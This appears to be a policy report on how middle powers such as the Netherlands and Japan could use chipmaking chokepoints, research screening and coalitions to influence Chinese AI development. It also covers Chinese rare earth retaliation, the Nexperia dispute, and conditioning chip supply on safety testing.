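The minister's letter cites the Dutch security services' assessment that the threat from foreign states remains as high as ever and that some states make acquiring advanced knowledge a strategic goal. The services would not accept joint papers or refusal rates as the right test of the rules, since preventing one serious leak could justify thousands of checks. The leak from the Netherlands that would help Chinese AI most would probably concern chipmaking rather than AI itself, because AI researchers already publish many of their methods, while no full working design for an EUV machine is public.

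That is a good reason to protect some laboratories, but a weaker reason to screen only universities. The former ASML engineers who reportedly helped build an EUV prototype in Shenzhen had learned their trade at a company. The minister also wrote that screening achieves little if a university and a company share sensitive technology and only some of the people involved go through checks.

Dutch universities say they already protect their knowledge, and in their response on Internetconsultatie.nl they called the bill "schijnveiligheid" (false security). The minister acknowledged that knowledge could still leak through closely linked institutions in neighbouring countries. Universities also feared that slow checks would send good candidates elsewhere, and that separating sensitive work from the rest of a department would be expensive. The Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, accepted that the risks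 were serious but doubted such a law would be proportionate or workable.

Much of the dispute is about which work counts as sensitive. The Dutch bill gave universities no framework for identifying high-risk departments, and the minister admitted that the government could not yet organise enough experts to advise on it. Canada's published lists are cruder but easier to follow, and universities there welcomed the clarity, according to *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules* (University Affairs). In Australia, universities won changes before the law passed. *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that scientists had feared they would need permits even to speak freely at international conferences.

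### Do the rules exempt safety research?

EU funding rules do not exempt AI safety research from limits on foreign participation. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) includes a project on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models that is open only to participants from the EU and countries associated with its research programmes. A European group that wanted to work with Tsinghua University to test models for hidden weaknesses would have to find other funding or ask for an exception.

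Canada's policy depends on the technology and the institution, regardless of the project's purpose, so a safety project with Beihang would lose its grant just as a project to build a stronger model would. But Canada's list of institutions omits Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, where many of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS safety statements work, so the policy still allows most of the partnerships they are likely to want. Australia's exemption for publishable research should also cover a lot of safety work, as long as the researchers do not need controlled technology.

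Chinese and foreign researchers have continued to exchange ideas at meetings, including those that led to the London safety statement and the second Singapore Consensus in 2026. Unlike a meeting, the research those documents recommend often needs both a joint grant and long access to a laboratory, for example if British and Chinese teams want to spend a year developing a shared test for deception.

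Gallo and colleagues recommend investment in open benchmarks and "pre-competitive carve-outs", which are exemptions for work that companies are not yet competing over. A narrow exemption for published tests would be fairly safe, because Chinese developers could use those tests anyway. Exempting everything called safety research would be much riskier. Teams that study a model's ability to attack computers may have to build working attacks, and research on reward hacking can make an agent more capable as well as more honest. Someone would have to judge such projects one at a time, and the Dutch government has already found that it is short of people who can do this.

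## How does Chinese retaliation limit these measures?

Restricting Chinese companies or research partners also hurts the country that does it, through lost sales and slower projects. China can add to that harm by withholding something the country needs. The p × L > C calculation then applies to the middle power. Its ministers have to guess whether Beijing will act and weigh the likely damage against the value of keeping their measure.

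China's strongest threat involves rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and heat-resistant coatings. The metals aren't especially scarce, but separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages. China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate the heavier ones, according to an estimate cited in 王 (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*.

### China's tools

| Tool | How it works | Examples |
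|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Officials approve, delay or refuse each sale | Gallium and germanium since 2023, seven rare earths since April 2025 |
| Lists of foreign organisations | Chinese suppliers face a ban or stricter checks when selling to them | Japanese defence and aerospace companies, 2026 |
| Anti-dumping cases | Officials investigate imports for unfairly low prices and can add duties | Australian barley and wine, Japanese chipmaking gas |
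| Customs delays | Officers leave goods uncleared at the port | Lithuanian goods, 2021 |
| Travel warnings and boycotts | Officials discourage tourists, and state media criticise foreign brands | South Korea, 2017; Japan, 2025 |
| Powers over foreign companies in China | Officials close shops or stop a local factory from exporting | Lotte's supermarkets, 2017; Nexperia's factory, 2025 |

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government restrict exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include rare earths. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, finds that British companies suffered mainly from delays in 2025 and were not completely cut off. Their imports of Chinese magnets fell from more than 100 tonnes in June 2024 to 59 tonnes in June 2025, then recovered.

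Officials can cause such delays without refusing any applications. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has set no deadline for reviewing sales to Japanese organisations on its watch list. Applicants also have to describe the final buyer and use in detail, and German carmakers had to promise in writing that no magnets would go to the military. Beijing learns from this paperwork which foreign factories depend on Chinese supplies, so it can target later restrictions more accurately.

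### The mineral controls that followed the chip rules

Beijing answered the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in radio chips, power electronics and optical equipment. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first DUV rule, China announced that exporters would need licences from August. Exports fell to zero that month and resumed as officials granted licences. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands withdrew its controls.

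The day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban did not cover South Korea, which had left Washington to write the rule. A middle power may therefore attract less retaliation by following an American rule than by writing its own.

China began requiring export licences for the seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs. On 9 October it announced much broader rules, modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

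Under the October rules, Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to approve exports of rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for either. They would do the same for rare earths used in AI research with possible military uses. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and their Dutch and Japanese suppliers, could all have needed Beijing's approval for some materials.

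After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended these rules for a year. The day before the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). It also extended a separate suspension of China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US until 27 January, though sales to the US military remain banned (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

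Neither extension removes the licensing rules of 2023 and April 2025. Two months is also very little time for a chipmaker to find another supplier. Beijing is negotiating a wider trade deal with Washington, and a short extension lets it bring the October rules back quickly if the talks go badly.

### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows how quickly China can hurt European industry. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in huge numbers but which have almost nothing to do with training AI models.

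On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia. He feared its management was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder. On 4 October Beijing stopped Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting, and within weeks carmakers were warning of shortages. Honda halted a factory in Mexico.

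Beijing began allowing exports again after the Trump–Xi meeting, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. This is the clearest recent case of a middle power softening a measure under Chinese pressure, although the minister could also say that he had got chip shipments restarted. The court's measures stayed in place because a minister has no power to lift them as part of a deal.

Nexperia has since split in practice. Its Dongguan factory, which accounted for about 70 percent of shipments before the dispute, has rebuilt its supply chain without the Dutch side, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over this rival supply chain (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

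In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China and plans to appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the court put in charge are now looking for investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, so the dispute has been expensive for the Chinese owner too.

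### The measures against Japan

Japan has faced the longest campaign of Chinese retaliation, which began over Taiwan rather than chip controls. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Beijing warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and stopped importing Japanese seafood. Analysts quoted by The Japan Times (2025) expected Beijing to refrain from restricting rare earth exports.

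They were proved wrong within seven weeks, when China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan on 6 January 2026 for any purpose that could strengthen its military. The ban also applies outside China (Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*), so a trader in another country could break Chinese law by passing the goods on. In February the commerce ministry banned dual-use sales to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on its watch list. Two further announcements covered 40 organisations, according to Thomson Reuters' *China adds japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026). In January China also opened an anti-dumping case against Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

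The ban formally covers military uses, but civilian companies have lost supplies too. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) found that China had exported no dysprosium or terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets, to Japan all year. Exports of some forms of tungsten had also stopped. Refined tungsten metal and the lighter rare earths still reached Japan, and the newspaper thought Beijing was keeping the pressure below a level that might provoke Washington.

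Yttrium matters most for chipmaking equipment. An etching machine carves patterns into wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine's interior. Toolmakers coat the interior parts with yttrium compounds so that particles don't flake off and ruin the wafer.

| Yttrium oxide | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports to Japan, January to September | 887 tonnes (2025) | 18 tonnes |
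| Japan's imports from all countries, January to September | Roughly 980 tonnes (2025) | 294 tonnes |

王 reports a European price of about $1.15 million a tonne in November, compared with $9,144 in China. The 869 tonnes that Japan did not get from China would have cost about $8 million at the Chinese price and $1 billion at the European one. But Japan could not have bought that much at any price, because companies were already competing for the stock left outside China.

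The damage to the wider economy is less clear. Corporate filings in July showed shortages spreading beyond the companies that buy minerals directly (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*), but the memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. The travel warning did limited harm because other visitors replaced most of the missing Chinese tourists. Total arrivals from January to October fell by only 2.5 percent (Ganglani, 2026, *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship*).

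Takaichi has not retracted her remarks. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, she said Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972, and she and Xi held no talks (Reuters, *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure*, 2026). Tokyo has asked Washington to press Beijing for more yttrium (Наумова, *FT*, 2026). China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japanese "remilitarization" (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). There is no sign that Japan has relaxed its chip equipment controls in return.

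### What a cut-off costs compared with lost sales

A government that tightens equipment controls risks losing its toolmakers' sales to China and being harmed by retaliation. Tokyo Electron's sales were ¥2.44 trillion in the year to March 2026. If China accounted for 34 percent of them, as it did in early 2025, its purchases were worth about ¥830 billion, or $5.5 billion at ¥150 to the dollar.

The Nomura Research Institute estimated that Japan would lose $4.3 billion of production if China cut off rare earths for three months, and $17 billion if it did so for a year (The New York Times' *China’s Threat to Block Rare Earths Has Put Japan on High Alert*). A one-year cut-off would therefore cost about three times as much as losing every Tokyo Electron sale to China. If ministers put the chance of such a cut-off at q, the expected damage is larger than the lost sales when

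q × 17 > 5.5, or q > 32 percent

That comparison assumes Japan stops all the company's Chinese sales. If Japan restricted only a tenth of them, perhaps by limiting servicing, the lost sales would be $0.55 billion and q would need to exceed only 3 percent. Retaliation can therefore be the main consideration even for a fairly narrow new control, if Beijing would respond as harshly to a small step as to a large one.

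Nomura's yearly figure is almost exactly four times its three-month figure, which suggests that Nomura assumed the same loss every month. Real losses would probably start small while companies used up their stockpiles, grow as those ran out and then shrink as new suppliers appeared. The total also doesn't show who would bear the losses. Tokyo Electron would lose the sales, but carmakers and engine makers would bear much of the retaliation. They employ many more voters than Tokyo Electron and have little to gain from slower Chinese AI.

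### Has retaliation changed policy?

Three older disputes had mixed results:

- **South Korea** agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. China halted group tours and closed most of the local supermarkets of Lotte, which had provided the site. Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. Seoul kept the system but said that October that it had no plans to add more launchers, join an American missile defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan.
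- **Australia** called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020. China put heavy duties on its barley and wine and blocked its coal, but kept buying the iron ore that Chinese steelmakers needed. Australia did not back down, and China lifted the barley and wine duties in 2023 and 2024.
- **Lithuania** let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021. Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods, and Beijing pressed multinationals to drop Lithuanian suppliers. Lithuania sold little to China directly, and it kept the office's name through the worst of the pressure.

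The measures that bear on chips and AI produced a similar mix:

| Measure | Beijing's response | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek restrictions, 2025 | Words | Italy, Taiwan and Australia kept theirs; South Korea reopened downloads after DeepSeek made changes |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Both kept them, and the Netherlands extended its own |
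| American HBM and equipment rules, December 2024 | Ban on three metals for the United States | Washington kept them |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, September 2025 | Export ban on the Chinese factory's parts | The minister suspended it after seven weeks |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | Warnings | Congress had not passed it by early December |

In February 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry complained that the app restrictions politicised trade and technology, but no trade measure is known to have followed. Losing some users of a free app does China little harm, whereas equipment controls threaten an industry that Beijing has spent years building. China also has few foreign chatbots left to ban in return, since ChatGPT and its main American rivals were never officially available there. A government can therefore probably restrict such apps to protect its users' data without much fear of retaliation.

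China has so far responded to the MATCH Act only with statements. Its commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the bill passes. The day before the Dutch trade minister criticised the bill in parliament, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers agreed to keep talking about semiconductors and export controls (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Fear of retaliation like that over Nexperia may have influenced the Dutch position, but ASML's sales and the bill's reach into Dutch law would be enough reason for the Dutch to object.

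A list of known measures also misses those that ministers considered and dropped. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* argues that dependence on Chinese minerals can constrain governments well before any crisis. The Netherlands and Japan still allow servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, which could reflect this constraint, but ordinary commercial interest would explain it just as well. Retaliation has rarely reversed a chip control once a government has adopted it, but it could still be preventing new ones.

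### What holds Beijing back

Retaliation could make it harder for China's own chip factories to get the machines they need. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. It planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell that material back to Chinese customers. By August it had no coating material to spare for export and was considering closing the office. If China cut off yttrium completely, that could also limit how many etching machines Tokyo Electron builds, including those for Chinese chip factories.

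China also imports much of its rare earth raw material, and Myanmar supplied 52 percent of those imports in the first ten months of 2025. After rebels in Myanmar seized important mines and imposed a levy, shipments to China fell to just over 300 tonnes in March 2025, 89 percent less than a year before. Beijing introduced its licences the following month, so Sanderson suggests that it may have acted partly to protect supplies for Chinese factories. Controls with that purpose would not end just because another government dropped a chip rule.

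Each time China restricts rare earth exports, it also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. China stopped rare earth shipments to Japan for nearly two months in 2010, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012). Japan then put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas. But diversification has been slow. Japan still bought 63 percent of its imported rare earth metals from China in 2024, and Lynas does not expect to produce yttrium in Malaysia until 2028. Japan will therefore probably stay exposed to Chinese restrictions during the next two years, when tighter equipment controls could do most to limit Chinese memory production.

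### Defences

Stockpiles can delay shortages, and recycling can replace some imports. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70 percent of its tungsten feedstock from recycled material. New mines need protection from low prices, because China can raise its production quotas until foreign competitors lose money. Japanese buyers have therefore guaranteed Lynas at least $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals. The G7 countries have pledged to get no more than 60 percent of their rare earths from any one country by 2030.

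Europe has so far relied partly on negotiation. In October 2026 it agreed with China on a "green channel" for rare earths and magnets. This should reduce delays, but it also gives Beijing another concession it could withdraw.

The EU has a way to retaliate as well, the anti-coercion instrument, which it proposed during the Lithuanian dispute and which took effect in December 2023. It works in stages:

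1. The European Commission examines whether a foreign government is using trade or investment to force a policy change, normally within four months.
2. Member states decide by qualified majority whether this is coercion, normally within eight weeks. No single country can veto the decision.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to it.
4. If that fails, the EU can impose tariffs, limit access to public contracts or restrict services and investment.

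The instrument's first two stages could take six months, and Nexperia's customers ran short of parts within a month. It is better suited to a long campaign like the one against Japan, though Japan is not an EU member and so cannot use it. It might still deter Beijing from starting such a campaign against the Netherlands, because China sells far more to the EU than to any single member. The EU can use the instrument against any country outside the bloc, including the United States. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the MATCH Act becomes law, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

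## Could middle powers do more by acting together?

China has usually retaliated against one country at a time, and a country that restricts exports alone can lose its sales to a competitor. Governments that acted together could share the retaliation and leave Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives. Most of the many proposals for such coalitions aim to slow AI everywhere or to secure access to American models, and few deal with what a coalition could get from Chinese developers.

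### The proposals

The mildest idea is to pool purchasing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea open their public contracts to each other's AI suppliers and commit in advance to buying from them. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year. The proposal aims to build up local industry, but the same contracts could require safety tests from any supplier, including Chinese ones. This would put little pressure on Chinese developers, since even a bloc supplying 30 percent of MiniMax's revenue brings it only about $12 million a year in gross profit.

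Other writers want to pool control over supplies. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj cites a list by Judith Dada in the Economist that includes Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. guywj would use these to bargain with Washington for access to the best American models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, would use them to stop Washington from blocking chip sales to a $500 billion frontier project run by allied democracies. The lithography, chipmaking equipment and memory matter most against China.

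Two proposals from 2024 would tie the supply of advanced chips to AI safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell advanced chips in quantity only to countries that an international agency had found to be regulating frontier AI properly. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part, because they control the supply chain. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adds a reward by having members share the benefits of frontier AI with countries that would otherwise miss out.

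The most drastic plan is a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that members restrict trade with any country pursuing superintelligence, escalating from export controls to complete economic isolation. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30 percent of GDP but only about 9 percent of the population, so they would need India or many smaller countries to join.

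### Asking for safety instead of a slowdown

Governments have mostly used chokepoints to slow Chinese AI. They could instead offer continued supply if Chinese developers took safety measures. The EU's AI Act does this with market access, but no government seems to have tried it with chips or machines. The United States has attached a different condition, letting Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites that deal as a precedent for making exports depend on safety.

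A coalition could choose from demands like these:

| Demand | How to check it | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Read it | Outsiders could hold the company to its own limits |
| Let an agreed institute test a model for 30 days before release | Compare the tested files with the published ones | The weights could leak, and rivals could release first |
| Hold back weights with dangerous cyber abilities | See whether they appear online | Users could switch to a less cautious rival |
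| Report large training runs | Data centre records, inspections, checks built into chips | Reports would reveal how much computing the company has |
| Stop training at a red line | Inspectors inside the company | Foreigners could halt its most important product |

Open weights make the second demand fairly easy to check. The institute can compute a hash of the weights it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and anyone can compare it with the hash of the published version. Checking a closed model such as Qwen4-Max is harder because the institute cannot easily tell whether the API is running the version it tested. The hash does not show whether the developer is using a stronger model internally in either case.

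Checking training itself is much harder. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips, random audits and usage reports from large data centres. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a secure processor that would monitor the data moving in and out of a chip and block computations that broke agreed rules. One such rule could require safety tests before a developer trained a model above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips is feasible because fewer than 20 factories make them. But a coalition would need Beijing's agreement to add secure processors to Huawei's chips or to inspect the Chinese factories that make them.

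The right target for a demand depends on which supply the coalition controls. ASML's Chinese customers are chip factories, and Moonshot can't do much about whether SMIC gets its machines serviced. If the coalition uses servicing as leverage, it therefore has to address its demand to Beijing, which can give orders to every developer. It can deal directly with a developer that wants to rent computing power. Thailand, for instance, could require Moonshot to agree to independent testing before renting a large cluster there, though the data centre might also need an American licence.

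Chinese developers might accept the demands that are easiest to meet. Zhipu has already held back a model's weights for two weeks to test its safeguards. Beijing is considering security reviews of frontier models, so it might not object to publishing some of the results. Several developers describe computing power as their main constraint, and Belfield points out that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips, while a conditional agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

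Beijing has stronger reasons to refuse a foreign inspection. Unreleased weights are valuable, and an institute that tests them for weaknesses also learns how to attack them. Checks built into chips would raise similar fears. A commentary on Fudan University's website warns that the location checks proposed in the US Congress could let American regulators trace servers even at research institutions in Europe and Asia. Beijing might also expect one concession to lead to larger demands.

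The coalition's promise may not be believable either. Complying only makes sense if it keeps supplies coming, and the Netherlands cannot guarantee that. Washington could block any EUV sale, and the MATCH Act would give it control over servicing too. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that American policy set out in advance what a product must do to face lighter restrictions. A coalition could also publish its safety conditions in advance, but it would still need Washington to honour the deal.

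A deal could be bad even if both sides kept it. If the Netherlands kept servicing machines in return for a month of testing, Chinese developers might end up with better-tested models but also more chips to build stronger ones. Someone who thinks those chips are the main danger should prefer to cut off servicing. The case for bargaining is better if China would soon replace the machines anyway, because the Netherlands would then be giving up leverage it was about to lose.

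### What a coalition adds to a threat

Middle powers that act together can raise the target's loss (L in the p × L > C test) by much more than each member's share of the market.

Suppose China buys 100 machines a year from three countries: 50 from A, 30 from B and 20 from C. Each country can raise its sales by up to half if another stops selling, and each machine that China goes without costs it $100 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

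| Who stops selling | Machines withheld | Replaced by the others | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, or C alone | 30 or 20 | All of them | Nothing |
| A alone | 50 | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| B and C | 50 | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| A and C | 70 | 15 | $5.5 billion |
| A and B | 80 | 10 | $7 billion |
| All three | 100 | None | $10 billion |

If complying would cost Beijing $3 billion, A cannot succeed alone even if its threat is certain. For A and B to succeed together, Beijing must believe there is at least a 43 percent chance that they will act. With all three countries, a 30 percent chance is enough. C had only a fifth of the market, but if it defects, China's loss falls by $3 billion because C also sells ten extra machines. If A defects, the threat from B and C is too small to work.

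The threat is also weaker if Beijing doubts that individual members will act. If it thinks each country has a 50 percent chance of acting, independently of the others, its expected loss is about $3.4 billion and it should comply. At 40 percent, the expected loss falls to $2.4 billion and it should refuse.

Sharing the cost of retaliation can make members more likely to act. Suppose retaliation would do $1.5 billion of damage, and each government values carrying out its threat at $1 billion, after subtracting its own lost sales. A government facing the retaliation alone would lose more than it gained by acting, so its threat would be a bluff. If three governments split the damage equally, each would lose $0.5 billion, which is less than it would gain. But sharing doesn't help if Beijing does $1.5 billion of damage to each of them. Members would also have to actually compensate one another,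 because a promise of solidarity wouldn't make up for losses such as Japan's missing yttrium.

A country can join shared export controls and still undercut its partners, as the Netherlands did in 2023. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, describes how new Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping restricted DUV machines to China after the controls began. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. The Dutch government revoked some of these licences after Washington complained.

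A coalition without the United States would need another way to enforce its rules. For the joint frontier project, Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, so that a member that left could not take them back. Equipment-making states could instead agree not to license restricted machines without a joint vote. But ministers who object to Washington deciding what ASML may sell might also object to giving Tokyo a vote.

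### States that deal with both sides

Some countries may have more influence as go-betweens than as members of a bloc. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China but cannot impose rules on either. Neither power can easily verify the other's claims about its AI, so both may need a third party whose audits and certificates they trust.

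Tran describes three ways to use this position. South Korea delays commitments and keeps its options open, as when it won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects and offers testing and certification that fit several countries' rules. India tries to change the agenda of negotiations, for example by adding development alongside security.

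Singapore's approach seems the most useful for safety. Singapore already hosts Chinese and Western scientists, and it could test a Chinese model without giving the weights to an American or British agency. A developer that refused a test in London might accept one in Singapore, especially if passing helped it win customers elsewhere in Asia. Tran's cases show that brokers can win exemptions and influence the wording of rules, but none involves a developer that changed its training because of a broker.

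Beijing and Washington both limit how independent a broker can be. The AI start-up Manus was founded in China and incorporated in Singapore, but the Chinese authorities still blocked its sale to Meta and ordered the companies to undo the deal, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. If Beijing treats Chinese model weights the same way, a laboratory in Singapore would need Beijing's permission to receive them.

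### Why a coalition might not form

The countries that control the most important supplies have different interests. According to Tran, more than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, so it has much more to lose than Canada. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or the UK would reliably join a project that Washington might oppose. They might be more willing to join one aimed at Chinese safety practices, particularly if Washington supported it, but these governments seldom worry about safety. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a summary of an expert workshop, finds that middle powers care much more about depending on foreign technology than about large-scale AI risks.

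Dependence on the United States is a harder problem. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed named Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back tougher controls, although ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could have. Dylan concludes that a middle power needs a supply that the other side cannot easily replace, a cut-off that hurts the other side more than it hurts the middle power, and the ability to withstand escalation. Against China, lithography meets the first condition for now. A coalition could help with the other two, but Japan's rare earth shortages suggest that withstanding escalation would still be difficult.

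Forethought, a research group, argues that the United States needs other liberal democracies to beat China, and that they should help it but use that need as leverage. This might get them better terms from Washington, but it would also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a safety demand was not just another attempt to hold China back.

Competitors outside the coalition would gain sales, as European and Japanese toolmakers did when the United States restricted its own toolmakers. Including every foreign supplier would solve part of this problem, but no coalition could include the Chinese toolmakers. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before the other side finds alternatives. Even a successful threat could lead Chinese factories to look for alternatives, since they would know it might be repeated.

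Some researchers think only the United States and China can settle the matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries. In a 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht says a global slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, and that getting concessions from Beijing in return would be even harder than getting Washington to agree.

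According to the plan for a middle-power treaty, a coalition could start without either superpower, and staying out would bring greater disadvantages as it grew. That seems optimistic for a ban on superintelligence, which both powers may see as a matter of survival. Persuading one Chinese company to let Singapore test a model before release would take far less pressure and wouldn't require Washington and Beijing to trust each other.

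### What governments have done together

Joint action in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed to secure supplies. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on minerals, chips and computing, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Neither initiative is known to make supplies conditional on how Chinese developers test their models. The Paris Call includes a promise of common evaluations, but it has no Chinese signatories and no supplies to withhold.

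Kazakhstan joined both the American and the Chinese groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the State Department sent it. The wording doesn't mention China and is broad enough to cover an independent coalition of middle powers, so Japan or South Korea might have to clear even a modest joint safety demand with Washington.
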